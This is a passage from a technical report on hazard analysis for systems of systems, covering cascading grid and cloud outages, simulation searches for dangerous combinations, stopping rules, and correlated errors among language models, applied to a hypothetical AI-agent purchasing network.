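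The formula assumes that *r* stays the same from round to round, that each failure triggers others independently, and that there is always something left to fail. In *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*, Dobson and Carreras (2010) checked the first assumption against ten years of a utility's records. On average, *r* was 0.29, which gives a total of about 1.4 outages for each initial one. But *r* was only 0.18 in the first round, rose to 0.38, 0.52 and 0.68 in the next three, and then levelled off at about 0.75. An outage late in a cascade therefore led to a total of about four, including itself. The overall average is much lower than the late values because most cascades end early. With the rising values, the model matched the observed sizes of cascades well. Dobson and Carreras found that reducing *r* in the early rounds does most to prevent long cascades.

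Their model predicts how many lines will fail but not which ones. A wiring diagram may not show which ones either, because when a line fails, its power shifts to other lines, and the one that overloads may be some distance away. *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph* (2015) treats outages as spreading through a network of influence that differs from the grid's physical layout.

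Separate ownership makes *r* easy to underestimate. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) extends the model to several types of failure that can trigger each other. In an invented example with two networks, each failure triggers an average of 0.5 others in its own network and 0.4 in the other. An owner who looks only at internal effects would expect one initial failure to lead to a total of 2 failures, including itself. The expected total across both networks is 10, because each failure triggers an average of 0.9 others.

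Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, model mutual dependence more directly. In their model, every power station needs one particular computer in a communication network, and every computer needs one particular power station. A station or computer works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network. Randomly removing some parts of one network disables their partners in the second. Those failures cut off more parts of the second network, which disables their partners in the first, and so on.

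A single large network with random connections, averaging four per part, keeps a connected core until about 75% of its parts are lost. By Buldyrev and colleagues' formula, two such networks that depend on each other collapse at a loss of about 39%. The collapse is also sudden, with the share of parts still working dropping from nearly a third to almost none. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of such models, also contrasts gradual decline in isolated networks with abrupt collapse in interdependent ones.

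The percentages don't apply to real systems, because the model leaves out batteries, second suppliers and repair crews. The model is more useful as a warning about hubs, the few parts with very many connections. Hubs make a single network robust against random failures, but when networks depend on each other, a hub may depend on a poorly connected partner and fail along with it. The purchasing network is much too small for either model, but its analyst can still ask the underlying question of whether each failure tends to cause more failures than it would if the other networks weren't there.

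### The Iberian blackout, April 2025

On 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Restoring it took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) gives the sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnect in Granada |
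| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe's grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

Generators disconnected to protect themselves from high voltage. Generators can hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating current that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Each group that disconnected stopped absorbing it, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. High voltage was therefore both a common cause of the disconnections and the way the cascade spread.

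Other safeguards that might have stopped the voltage rise were weak. Most renewable plants didn't adjust to voltage, because the rules required them to keep reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. Operators manually connected the devices that lower voltage, which took too long. The emergency plans automatically cut off customers, as designed, but that is meant to correct a shortage of generation. Cutting off customers can make high voltage worse, according to EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026).

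The one-element rule didn't prevent the blackout. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), says that events went far beyond what the rule covers. It also says that its planning assumed every generator would meet its obligations, but that some absorbed too little reactive power and others disconnected when they shouldn't have. EPRI, a power research institute, puts more weight on the system's long history of high voltage and on the number of voltage-controlling generators scheduled that day, which was the lowest of any day in 2025. Neither account is disinterested, since Red Eléctrica ran the grid and two power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's work. ENTSO-E's panel found many contributing causes, including some from both accounts, but no single root cause.

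Engineers knew that generators need an acceptable voltage and that voltage depends partly on generators, so a dependency map would have shown the loop, but not that it was about to run away. That depended on numbers such as the voltage at which each plant's protection would act and how quickly anyone could respond. The panel found that many protection settings departed from the requirements or didn't suit the system's needs. Some were in third-party substations that connected several renewable plants to the grid.

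Collecting those numbers in advance would have been hard. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) reports that the investigating panel, despite its legal mandate, had significant difficulty getting good data from several Spanish distribution and generation companies even after the event.

### The Amazon Web Services outage, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing from groups of data centres called regions. On the night of 19 October 2025, its database service DynamoDB became unreachable in the Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* traces this to two copies of a program that updates the service's internet addresses. One copy ran unusually slowly and overwrote a new list of addresses with an old one. The other copy then deleted the old list because it was out of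 date, which left the service with no addresses in that region.

Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but the disruption lasted more than fourteen because it had spread to other services. An outside analyst with a reasonable map would have seen some of the path:

| Link in the chain | Would a map have shown it? |
|---|---|
| The two programs leave DynamoDB without an address | No, because it happened inside one service |
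| AWS can't start new virtual servers, because it uses DynamoDB to manage the machines they run on | Broadly, if AWS disclosed the dependence |
| After DynamoDB returns, so many machines need checking that the checks expire before they finish | No, because the overload came from the recovery |
| Load balancers, which share out traffic, take healthy servers out of use because their network settings arrive late | Partly, since the map would show the link but not the effect of a delay |
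| Customers worldwide can't use one kind of login for the data warehouse Redshift | No, because a defect made Redshift rely on Northern Virginia everywhere |

The broad dependence on DynamoDB was already public knowledge. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts*, about an outage in September 2015, names several services that stored their own data in DynamoDB. It also describes a similar problem with recovery, in which servers that got no response kept retrying and the overload lasted until engineers paused the requests.

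A plain arrow from one service to another would also have overstated the damage. Virtual servers that were already running stayed healthy, because only starting or changing a server required DynamoDB. For each arrow, an analyst should record which activity needs the other system and how long that activity can continue without it.

### Weaknesses of the existing tools

The UK's National Infrastructure Commission ordered two reviews of such failures. In one, *Understanding Emergent Behaviour within the Economic Infrastructure System-of-Systems*, Carhart, Pregnolato and Rosenberg (2020) found that most traditional methods split the whole into separate systems, follow causes in one direction and tend to ignore feedback. During Superstorm Sandy in 2012, for example, power cuts hampered the removal of floodwater, and the fuel shortages that followed hampered the restoration of power. An analysis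 that traced only the consequences of the power cuts would miss the effect of the fuel shortages on restoring power.

The other review, Naghshbandi, Varga and Dolan's *Review of emergent behaviours of systems comparable to infrastructure systems* (2020), starts from emergent failures, which it defines as large disruptions of the whole while none of its systems has failed. Carhart and colleagues give an example from Victoria and London Bridge in London in 2019, when backup systems didn't start because the power supply hadn't failed badly enough to trigger them. Someone tracing the effects of a total power failure would have assumed that the backups were running.

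Carhart and colleagues suggest three alternatives: AcciMap, which diagrams decisions and information at each level of authority; FRAM; and STAMP, the accident model behind STPA. They concede that these methods lack guidance on how to apply them and that industry has used them unevenly. They also found few real infrastructure failures documented as emergent, so there is little evidence that the alternatives would do better.

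### Mapping the purchasing network

Suppose that the five owners tell the manufacturer's analyst what their systems run on:

| Constituent | AI model | Computing | If that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying agent | Provider A | Cloud region North | Switches to Provider B's model, but has no second region |
| Selling agent | Provider A | Cloud region South | Stops |
| Booking agent | Provider B | Cloud region North | Staff take bookings by phone |
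| Payment service | None | The bank's own data centres | A second data centre takes over |
| Price-data service | None | Cloud region North | Subscribers keep the last price |

The analyst can now apply the one-element rule, removing in turn each of the five constituents and the elements outside that original list, which matter most. If region North fails, the buying agent, the booking agent and the price service all go down. If Provider A fails, the selling agent stops. The buying agent switches to Provider B as planned but gets no quotes, so the manufacturer's backup doesn't protect its supply of wire.

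Several failures at this level occurred in 2025. In June, a routine software update cut many of OpenAI's servers off from their network, and ChatGPT and the company's service for developers returned errors for hours. This would be a common cause of failure for any agents that used OpenAI's models. The AWS outage in October took the AI search service Perplexity offline, so its users had a second-order dependence on data centers in Northern Virginia that few of them probably knew about. In November, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, disrupted access to both ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A business that kept one as a backup for the other could have lost both if it reached them through Cloudflare.

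The harm an outage does depends partly on whether it outlasts the factory's stock. If the factory holds six days' stock of wire, a fourteen-hour outage is a nuisance. The hours afterwards may be riskier, since the buying agent may send every delayed order at once and repeat those that get no prompt answer. If a thousand other customers' agents do the same, they could keep the selling agent overloaded, much as the retrying servers did in 2015. The manufacturer can make its agent wait longer after each failed attempt, and should limit how many orders it sends in the first hour after an outage.

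### Information that AI deployers seldom publish

To draw the table above, the analyst needed facts that companies using AI agents seldom publish. A useful request to each owner would cover:

- the model provider, model version and cloud region, including those of any backup;
- how long the agent waits for a reply, how often it retries, and what it does if none comes;
- how long the service can continue without each of its suppliers;
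- the start and end times of past outages.

Owners have some good reasons to stay silent. A list of single points of failure would be useful to an attacker, and a provider may reserve the right to move work between regions without notice. But nobody can estimate *r* without dated records. Dobson and Carreras could estimate it because American transmission companies must report the time of each line outage to the nearest minute. The purchasing network has no such record, so its analyst can identify the paths a failure might take but can't estimate how often it would take them.

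Even a complete map of outages would treat every system as either working or stopped, but an AI agent can keep working and be wrong. The AWS outage included a small example of this kind of failure. The company's support site was designed to bypass the system that checks customers' accounts if that system didn't respond successfully. The system did respond, but with invalid answers, so the site didn't bypass it and turned legitimate customers away.

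In the purchasing network, the price-data service might publish last month's copper price under today's date. The buying and selling agents would both accept it, and no backup would start, because backups start only when a service stops responding. The error would spread until somebody checked the price, even past agents with an alternative source that would have stopped an outage. The analyst can reuse the map by also asking, for each arrow, who would notice if the value were wrong but looked right. A second agent may miss the error, since similar models can make the same mistake. The manufacturer could compare the price with the figure that the metals exchange publishes, which would reveal an error by the data company but not one by the exchange.

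## Searching simulations for dangerous combinations

A wrong copper price may do no harm unless the factory is also short of wire and the selling agent is slow to reply. Analysts using worksheets and diagrams can inspect only a small share of such combinations. With a simulation, they can run thousands and examine the ones that end in harm. But somebody has to build the simulation first, and some of the hazards it produces may not exist in the real system.

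Timing is another reason to simulate. Blom, Everdij and Bouarfa (2016), in *Emergent Behaviour*, describe a plan to let aircraft regularly taxi across a runway that others were using for take-off. An alarm would warn the controller if a crossing aircraft and a departing one were about to use the runway at the same time. Early assessments with fault trees and similar diagrams estimated that the alarm would reduce risk significantly. When researchers simulated how the pilots, controller and equipment acted over time, the alarm added little. By the time the controller could pass on a warning, one of the pilots had usually seen the problem and begun to deal with it. If neither pilot had, the warning often came too late to help.

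### Learning rules from simulated accidents

*System of systems hazard analysis using simulation and machine learning* (Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly, 2006) describes a method developed at the University of York. Its "agents" are small programs with fixed rules, not AI agents.

1. Model each constituent as an agent with physical abilities, such as a flying speed, and rules of behaviour.
2. List the channels through which agents can affect each other, including shared airspace, and apply guide words such as "late" or "conflicting" to each one. This gives a list of deviations.
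3. Run the simulation with many combinations of deviations, starting with the smallest, because many failures at once are very unlikely.
4. Use machine learning to find rules that link deviations to accidents.
5. Have people examine the rules and the recorded runs, decide whether each rule reflects the real system or a quirk of the simulation, and look for a remedy.

For step 4 they used a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. A neural network might also have predicted the accidents, but an analyst couldn't easily have seen how it reached its predictions.

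The researchers tried the method on a simulated military unit fighting guerrillas. In the simulation, drones search for enemy positions and add them to a shared picture. Driverless guns fire on each position until the drones report that the enemy is weak enough, and then helicopters carrying infantry fly in. The model had 18 possible failures, such as a drone losing its radio. Each could be present or absent, so there were 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations. The researchers ran all of them to find which hazards existed, but gave the learning program only the first 8,000 runs, because nobody could run every combination for a larger system.

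| Accident | Number of the 8,000 runs in which it occurred |
|---|---|
| Enemy fire hits a helicopter | 6,657 to 6,966, depending on the helicopter |
| Two drones collide | 2,048 for one pair, 3,904 for another |
| The unit's own guns hit a landed helicopter | 14 for each of two helicopters |
| A helicopter collides with a drone or another helicopter | 0 |

The most interesting rule was for the rarest accident, in which a gun hit the first helicopter. This happened only if drone 4 had lost its radio, drone 2 still had its own, and the gun was not aiming consistently to one side. When the researchers watched these runs, they saw that the loss of drone 4's radio changed the order in which the unit discovered enemy positions. That changed where the guns fired and where the helicopters flew, and sometimes a helicopter flew where a gun was firing. If drone 2 also lost its radio, the order changed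 again and the helicopter was safe. An analyst who assumed that more failures always mean more danger would have missed this. The researchers suggested sharing the search area more evenly among the drones, perhaps by adding another.

They also estimated how likely each rule was to apply. They gave every failure a chance of 1 in 1,000 and ignored anything rarer than 1 in 100 billion. Four independent failures have a chance of 1 in a trillion, so only the 988 combinations of three or fewer failures remained. The researchers admit that assuming independence is somewhat naive. A faulty software update could disable four drones' radios at once, but their method would exclude that case as too rare.

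The researchers judged the method successful because it produced rules for all three hazards they already knew about. They did not compare it with the work of an engineer who lacked that knowledge, and they say it remains unclear whether someone studying the rules would discover the hazards or merely note that accidents can happen. Some of the rules were also less useful than their accuracy suggests. Only 192 of the 8,000 runs were free of accidents, and the program learned each rule by comparing the runs that contained a given accident with those 192. The rules for enemy fire on the first helicopter were right 96.7% of the time, slightly less than the 97.2% that would have come from always predicting an accident.

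Alexander and Kelly later expanded the method in *Supporting systems of systems hazard analysis using multi-agent simulation* (2013). They added a procedure for building the model from existing design documents and a way to trace an accident back through the agents' behaviour.

### Breeding worse traffic

When there are too many combinations to simulate even a useful sample of them, a program can search for the dangerous ones. ASHiCS, another York project, did this for air traffic. Clegg and Alexander's *Searching air sectors for risk* describes a simulated block of airspace with one controller and twenty aircraft. An aircraft at 33,000 feet suddenly loses cabin pressure and has to descend to 10,000 feet, possibly through traffic at 23,000 and 19,000 feet.

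Each of the twenty aircraft could enter at any second of an hour, so there were 3,600²⁰, or about 10⁷¹, ways to choose the entry times. Many of these are equivalent because some aircraft have the same type and path, but even if all twenty were interchangeable, more than 10⁵² distinct ways would remain.

The program began with 100 random scenarios and gave each a risk score. The score combined several weighted measures, such as how well the aircraft stayed apart and how much work their conflicts gave the controller. It had no unit and was not a probability. The program then made three copies of each of the 20 highest-scoring scenarios, with slightly different entry times, and added 40 new random scenarios. It repeated this for up to 250 generations.

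The search worked much better when the alterations were small. When the program could move an entry time by up to 300 seconds, most changes ruined a dangerous scenario, and random scenarios kept beating the altered ones. With a limit of 30 seconds, the altered scenarios steadily displaced the random ones. For comparison, the researchers ran a million random scenarios, which took about a week. The best of these fell well short of the best evolved scenarios and only matched what the search had reached after about 15,000 runs.

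Clegg and Alexander hoped to find a pattern in the traffic that would predict high risk, so that later searches could be smaller, but they found none. The score correlated at most weakly with the time the stricken aircraft entered and with the place where it lost pressure. They compared only scenarios with medium to high scores, so they may have missed whatever separates these scenarios from safe traffic. Their method would also have missed the effect of several aircraft flying close together.

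The project then added a storm moving across the airspace. The University of York's *Final Project Report* (2013) describes a second search, which tested 5,000 close variants of the highest-scoring scenario from the first. That scenario had scored just under 2,500. Only three variants scored higher, and most scored far lower. All the reported conflicts involved just three of the twenty aircraft, so the danger depended on a few entry times being almost exactly right. The results suggest that the first search had nearly reached a local peak, though the report acknowledges that there could be a higher one elsewhere.

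The project team had expected to find new kinds of hazard and "know them when we saw them", but acknowledged that they had not achieved this. They wrote that next time they would plant known faults in a simulation to see whether the search found them, and would look for new hazards only as part of a real development project. They had little experience of air traffic, and the experts who could have helped had little reason to spend time on the project. The simulator also limited what they could study. The work took 359 days of staff time and cost about €280,000.

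### Searching for likely accidents

A search that only maximises risk may find events that would never happen. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020) tested prototypes of ACAS X, a successor to the collision-avoidance system TCAS. Their program searched for near collisions by choosing the pilots' manoeuvres step by step. It scored higher when the aircraft came closer together and lower when the manoeuvres were improbable. It found a near collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. These are not accident rates, because the researchers started from dangerous situations and the program was designed to make them worse.

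In some of the encounters with three aircraft, every unit followed its rules, but the rules were inadequate. ACAS X units coordinate in pairs, so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. With three aircraft, each could receive contradictory messages from the other two. Normally only one aircraft does, and it stays level while the others go around it. In these runs all three received contradictory messages, and the system told them to follow the same climb rate, so they converged without gaining any vertical separation. Checking each pair of aircraft separately would not have revealed the problem. The result shows that such a search can find a real hazard, although the developers already knew about this one.

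Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side to look for encounters in which one failed and the other didn't. From 2,700 starting situations, they found 28 flight paths on which only ACAS X had a near collision, and a reverse search found 39 on which only TCAS did. When the manufacturer updates its buying agent, it could likewise search for conditions in which the new version loses money and the old one doesn't.

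Some of the near collisions depended on the simulator not modelling how traffic alerts affect pilots. In several, a pilot suddenly flew towards another aircraft just before passing it. Real pilots would already have had an alert and would probably have been more careful.

### Rare events and the limits of a model

Air traffic analysts often want to know the probability of a crash, and Blom, Everdij, Stroeve and colleagues have built agent-based models to estimate it. The direct approach is to run the model many times with random variations and calculate the fraction of runs that end in a crash. But mid-air collisions happen about once in a billion flight hours, so almost every run would end without one.

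One remedy is to divide the path to an accident into stages. Suppose that every collision has to pass through four stages, and that an aircraft at one stage has a 1 in 100 chance of reaching the next, starting from normal flight. The probability of a collision is then

(1/100)⁴ = 1/100,000,000.

Direct simulation would need 100 million runs, on average, to produce one collision. With stages, the analyst starts 1,000 runs, keeps the ten or so that reach the first stage, makes 1,000 copies from those, and repeats this for each later stage, getting an estimate from about 4,000 partial runs. This works only if every accident passes through the chosen stages and the saved state contains everything that affects what happens next. For an AI agent, that includes its conversation so far. The manufacturer can save and copy its own agent's conversation, but not the state of the bank's systems.

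Simulation can also show that a combination is safer than people expected. Blom and colleagues report on a design in which pilots would keep their aircraft apart without a controller, an idea researchers had disagreed about for years. One layer of software plans routes that don't conflict, and another makes short-term course changes. At three times the traffic of a busy day in 2005, aircraft came dangerously close less often in the simulation than in UK airspace under controllers. The short-term layer did better than its designers had expected, but only when the planning layer was working properly, so an analyst who tested each layer alone would have underrated the pair.

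Blom, Stroeve and Bosse (2013), in *Modelling of potential hazards in agent-based safety risk analysis*, examined how many air traffic hazards such models can represent. They reduced a database of more than 4,000 hazards to 525 distinct ones, took about half of these at random, and judged whether their models could represent each one. The models are built from what they call model constructs, which describe such things as equipment failures, human error and trust.

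| Model constructs available | Hazards well represented | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 already in use | 58% | 11% | 30% |
| 24, after adding 11 from another research group | 80% | 7% | 14% |
| 38, after adding 14 new ones | 92% | 6% | Under 3% |

The summary figure of over 97% of hazards captured by 38 constructs combines the first two columns of percentages. The increase in coverage from 13 constructs to 24 came mainly from better models of people. According to *Agent-Based Modelling of Hazards in ATM*, coverage rose from 50% to 85% for hazards involving pilots and from 42% to 87% for those involving controllers.

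It is easy to read too much into the 97% figure, because the researchers created the last 14 constructs specifically for hazards that the others had missed. Ten of those 14 represent only one hazard each, so high coverage of the same set of hazards was almost guaranteed. The researchers kept the other half of the database for a later test, which would be more informative. They also judged coverage by "mental simulation", meaning that a team reasoned about what a model would do without running it.

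The study shows that modellers could represent most of the hazards in the database once somebody had thought of them. The hazards came mostly from sessions in which pilots, controllers and other experts suggested what might go wrong, so even perfect coverage would not mean that the models could discover 97% of hazards. A simulation can reveal new combinations of the mechanisms its builders included, as with the drones' radios, but not a mechanism they left out. If every price in a simulated purchasing network is a plain number, no search will reveal that one agent quotes per pound and another reads the figure as per kilogram.

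One construct that is especially relevant to AI agents covers cases in which people or machines have different pictures of the situation without knowing it. It applied to 41% of the hazards, more than twice as many as any other construct. For example, a pilot mishears an instruction to climb to 31,000 feet as 32,000 and enters 32,000 into the aircraft's computer. The controller, the pilot and the computer all carry on normally until the aircraft fails to level off at 31,000. A model of the purchasing network likewise needs a separate record of what each party believes the current order is.

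### Markets made of AI agents

The York researchers had to write rules for every drone and helicopter. With AI agents, an engineer can put the agents themselves into a simulated market and see what they do. Microsoft researchers did this in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025). Agents representing 100 customers searched for suitable businesses among 300, exchanged messages with those businesses' agents and paid them.

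The best models came close to the ideal result for customers, but only with an ideal search tool, and they did much worse as the market grew. All the models strongly favoured the first offer, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as better quality. A worksheet of faulty messages would not reveal this, because the offers may be accurate. If buying agents for wire behave the same way, suppliers will have a reason to quote before checking their stock, and more orders will have their terms changed afterwards. The models date from 2025, so anyone relying on the numbers should repeat the experiment with current models.

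The experiments by Shekkizhar and colleagues and by Chugh and colleagues are closer to the purchasing network, since their agents worked for different people. The researchers mostly compared conditions they had chosen in advance. An engineer could instead use a search like the one in ASHiCS to vary the conditions in either testbed, including whether an agent keeps a single record of all its conversations, which made a large difference to the group meetings. A hand-built model of the agent would probably have left out this detail.

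Running real agents removes the need to write rules for their behaviour, but the analyst still has to guess at much else. The manufacturer can run its own buying agent but needs a stand-in for the supplier's. Even if the stand-in uses the same model, the supplier's private instructions may make the real agent behave quite differently, and the supplier can change those instructions at any time. The simulation also leaves out the purchasing manager and the supplier's staff unless other models play them. A model playing the manager may read every approval request carefully, whereas a real manager with forty requests may approve them all. The same simulation can also turn out differently each time, so the analyst has to repeat it, and each run costs money.

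### A small search for the purchasing network

The manufacturer could begin with its own buying agent, a stand-in for the selling agent, and simple programs for the carrier, the bank and the price-data service. No real money or orders should be within reach. The analyst then chooses what to vary:

| Variable | Normal value | Other values to try |
|---|---|---|
| Days in a row on which copper moves more than 10% | 0 | 1, 2, 3 |
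| Stock of wire at the start | 6 days | 4 days, 2 days |
| Selling agent's replies | Prompt | 50 minutes late, missing |
| Carrier's delivery date | On time | Late, missing |
| Bank's confirmation | On time | Late, missing |
| Terms after acceptance | Unchanged | Part of the load delayed, new price |
| How long a quote lasts | 1 hour | 10 minutes |
| Model behind the selling agent | The likeliest one | Another provider's |

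There are 3,888 combinations. At 20 runs each and an assumed €0.50 a run, trying them all would cost about €39,000. The analyst starts with the 113 that change at most two variables from normal, because running those would cost only €1,130.

A simple harm score in euros is

H = M + 20,000 × D + 500 × L,

where M is the money that any of the five owners loses through wrong, repeated or missing payments, D is the number of days the factory has no wire, and L is the number of wasted lorry journeys. The weights are assumptions that the manufacturer should replace with its own costs. Paying €39,600 twice and wasting one journey scores 40,100, while two days without wire scores 40,000. The analyst should therefore keep the three parts as well as the total, or the search may fill its list with duplicate payments and drop the shortages. Most runs will score zero, so it also helps to record near misses,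 such as the lowest stock reached. Lee and colleagues used the distance between aircraft in the same way, to guide the search before anything had gone wrong.

After the first 113 cases, the search continues in batches of 50. The program makes 30 of them by changing one value in the worst cases so far, and picks the other 20 at random in case the worst ones are elsewhere. The analyst stops after two batches in a row with no new chain of events, or after 500 further cases, whichever comes first. The whole search, including the first stage, costs at most €6,130. It is better to fix the stopping rule before starting, because an analyst may be tempted to declare the network safe after one batch with no new chain. If the search stops at the 500-case limit, that is because the budget has run out, and it isn't evidence that the network is safe.

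A harmful response that occurs once in 20 runs on average still has a 36% chance of not appearing in any given set of 20. A case can also reach the top of the list because one of its runs went unusually badly. So the analyst runs the ten worst cases another 60 times each, for about €300, before taking them seriously.

The last job is to check that a finding isn't an artefact of the simulator. Suppose that the factory runs out of wire after a single day of unstable prices. The recorded messages show that every new quote expires just before the buying agent answers it. They also show that the simulator delivers messages once an hour, which is exactly how long a quote lasts. The trap may be in the simulator and not in the network. The analyst can:

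- deliver the messages at random times and see whether the factory still runs out;
- return each changed variable to normal in turn, to see which ones the harm needs;
- put a different model behind the selling agent;
- ask the supplier how its agent treats an expired quote, or whether it will repeat the case on a test account.

If the shortage disappears when messages arrive at random times, the analyst corrects the simulator and carries on. If it persists, the manufacturer can have its agent answer quotes within minutes, whatever the supplier says. A framework by Paunovski, Eleftherakis and Cowling, in *Proceedings of the 2008 Workshop on Complex Systems Modelling and Simulation* (Stepney, Polack and Welch, 2008), follows a similar order. Researchers first check that a model behaves as expected and then treat each explanation of a surprising result as a hypothesis to test by changing the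 model.

A simulator can also hide hazards, and these are harder to notice because they produce no strange result to investigate. If the simulated bank always confirms payments correctly, no search will find a double payment caused by the bank's mistakes. The manufacturer can test for some of these gaps by recreating the conditions of a past duplicate order from its own records and seeing whether the simulated agents repeat it. It can also follow the ASHiCS team's advice and plant a fault, for example by removing the reference numbers that let the supplier recognise a repeated order. If the search doesn't find the resulting duplicates, the analyst should fix the simulator or the search before trusting any results about the real network.

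## Judging what the analysis missed and when it has expired

Once the worksheets, diagrams and simulations are finished, the manufacturer has a list of hazards but cannot know whether it is complete, because there is no master list to check it against. Rae and Alexander observe that no deterministic method will find every hazard for a system.

Redmond thinks nobody should operate a system of systems without knowing its residual risk, the risk that remains after analysis and mitigation, including risk from hazards nobody found. He also doubts that any analysis of such a system will cover everything, so the residual risk has to be partly estimated. He sorts interface hazards into three groups: those the search found, those that follow from each system's records but that the search stopped before reaching, and those missed because the records are wrong or incomplete. He offers a stopping rule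 for the second group, but only general advice for the third, such as using experienced engineers, suitable guide words and thorough records.

### Redmond's stopping rule

Each event that Redmond's search adds to a chain makes the chain less likely. He argues that the search can stop after five events because any longer chain will be "improbable", meaning that it has a chance below one in a million over the system's life. This argument holds only if a combination of two "frequent" events, each with a chance above 1 in 10, is less than frequent.

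Redmond's example table fails this condition. It rates a combination of two "frequent" events as "frequent", so a chain of such events keeps that rating at any length. Two of his four tables meet the condition, but in one of them a chain of frequent events falls to "remote" at the fourth event and stays there however long the chain gets. The rule works only with the most optimistic table, which puts every probability at the bottom of its range, and Redmond advises using a more cautious table when safety matters most. For the tables that fail the condition, he suggests searching four steps beyond the number of frequent events. That doesn't work either, because a chain of "probable" events also falls to "remote" and stays there.

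Like the table behind his published ratings, the example table can give two answers for the same chain. Take two occasional events and a probable one:

- If the analyst combines the two occasional events first, the result is remote, and adding the probable event leaves it at remote.
- If the analyst combines one occasional event with the probable one first, the result is again remote, but adding the other occasional event makes it improbable.

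Redmond says the order makes no difference, which is true when multiplying numbers but not when rounding to a word after every step. The chance of the whole chain lies between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 100,000, and the boundary between "remote" and "improbable" falls inside that range. An analyst can avoid the problem by multiplying the ranges and choosing a word only at the end.

Numbers also show how much the word "frequent" covers:

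| Chance at every link | Chance of a five-link chain | Links needed to get below one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 7 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 32 | 20 |
| 9 in 10 | 59% | 132 |

Even in the first row, five links aren't enough to make the chain improbable. Among AI agents, a frequent event may well have a chance near 1, which Redmond treats as a mathematical curiosity that won't arise in practice. The agents that Shekkizhar and colleagues tested never checked each other's claims at the source, so a plausible wrong price could pass through several agents with almost no chance of being stopped.

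Redmond's rule limits the chance of each chain but not the total risk from all of them. Even if every long chain is improbable, there may be a great many. If each faulty system can pass its fault to ten others, a single fault can spread along 100,000 different chains of five links. If each chain has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an accident over the system's life, together they cause 0.1 accidents on average, which few owners would ignore.

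A better test of whether to stop uses *r*, the average number of failures that each one triggers in a cascade. If *r* stays constant, the failures more than five steps from the start add up, on average, to

*r*⁶/(1 − *r*)

for each initial failure. With ten neighbours and a 5% chance of passing the fault to each, *r* is 0.5 and the total is about 0.03. With a 9% chance, *r* is 0.9 and the total is 5.3, so stopping at five steps would leave out most of the damage. The purchasing network is too small for this formula, but its analyst can simply follow every chain to its end, and should worry more about hazards that the records leave out.

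### Mistakes that agents share

Multiplying the probabilities along a chain is correct only if each one takes the earlier failures into account. Redmond defines his links this way, but an analyst who has measured each agent separately can easily forget it. Suppose the manufacturer adds a second agent to check the buying agent's reading of each quote, and each agent is wrong in 1% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.01% of cases, or 1 order in 10,000. If the second is wrong in half the cases where the first is, both are wrong in 0.5% of cases, or 50 orders in 10,000.

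Several studies have measured how far language models' errors are from being independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On another, with 349 models and more possible answers, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models were more likely to agree if they shared a developer or a basic design. More accurate models were also more likely to agree, even when they had different developers.

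The 60% figure is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not the chance that the second model is wrong when the first one is. If the manufacturer's two agents are both wrong on 0.5% of orders and agree in 60% of those cases, they will agree on a wrong answer in 0.3% of orders, or 30 in 10,000. In the other 20 double errors, they disagree, and software that compares their answers can raise an alarm. The real share of agreement might be lower, because a misread price has more possible wrong values than a multiple-choice question.

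*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models fail on the same cases. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. On average, 65.9% of pairs of programs shared significantly more failures than independent programs would have. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the share rose to 71.8%. A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independence would have given. When all five programs came from one model, voting achieved only 24% of that potential gain.

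Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, but in the programming study the stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. The two studies measured different things and used models that are now old, so neither result establishes how two current agents would behave on quotes for wire.

Choosing different models helps somewhat. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by how well their answers compressed together, after allowing for length and the characters used. Pairs whose answers had less structure in common shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Groups of five models chosen for low shared structure gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning brought no such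 benefit once the researchers allowed for shared structure. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that using models from different vendors is weak evidence of independence, partly because vendors train on overlapping public data, and recommends measuring again whenever a model is updated.

The manufacturer can measure this by giving both agents 10,000 old quotes with known correct readings. If the buying agent misreads 100 and the checker misreads 50 of those 100, the checker catches half of the errors, although its overall error rate may suggest it would catch 99%. For a payment, the software check against the accepted terms is probably better than a second model, because it isn't affected by the things that confuse a model reading an email.

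### Estimating what two teams missed

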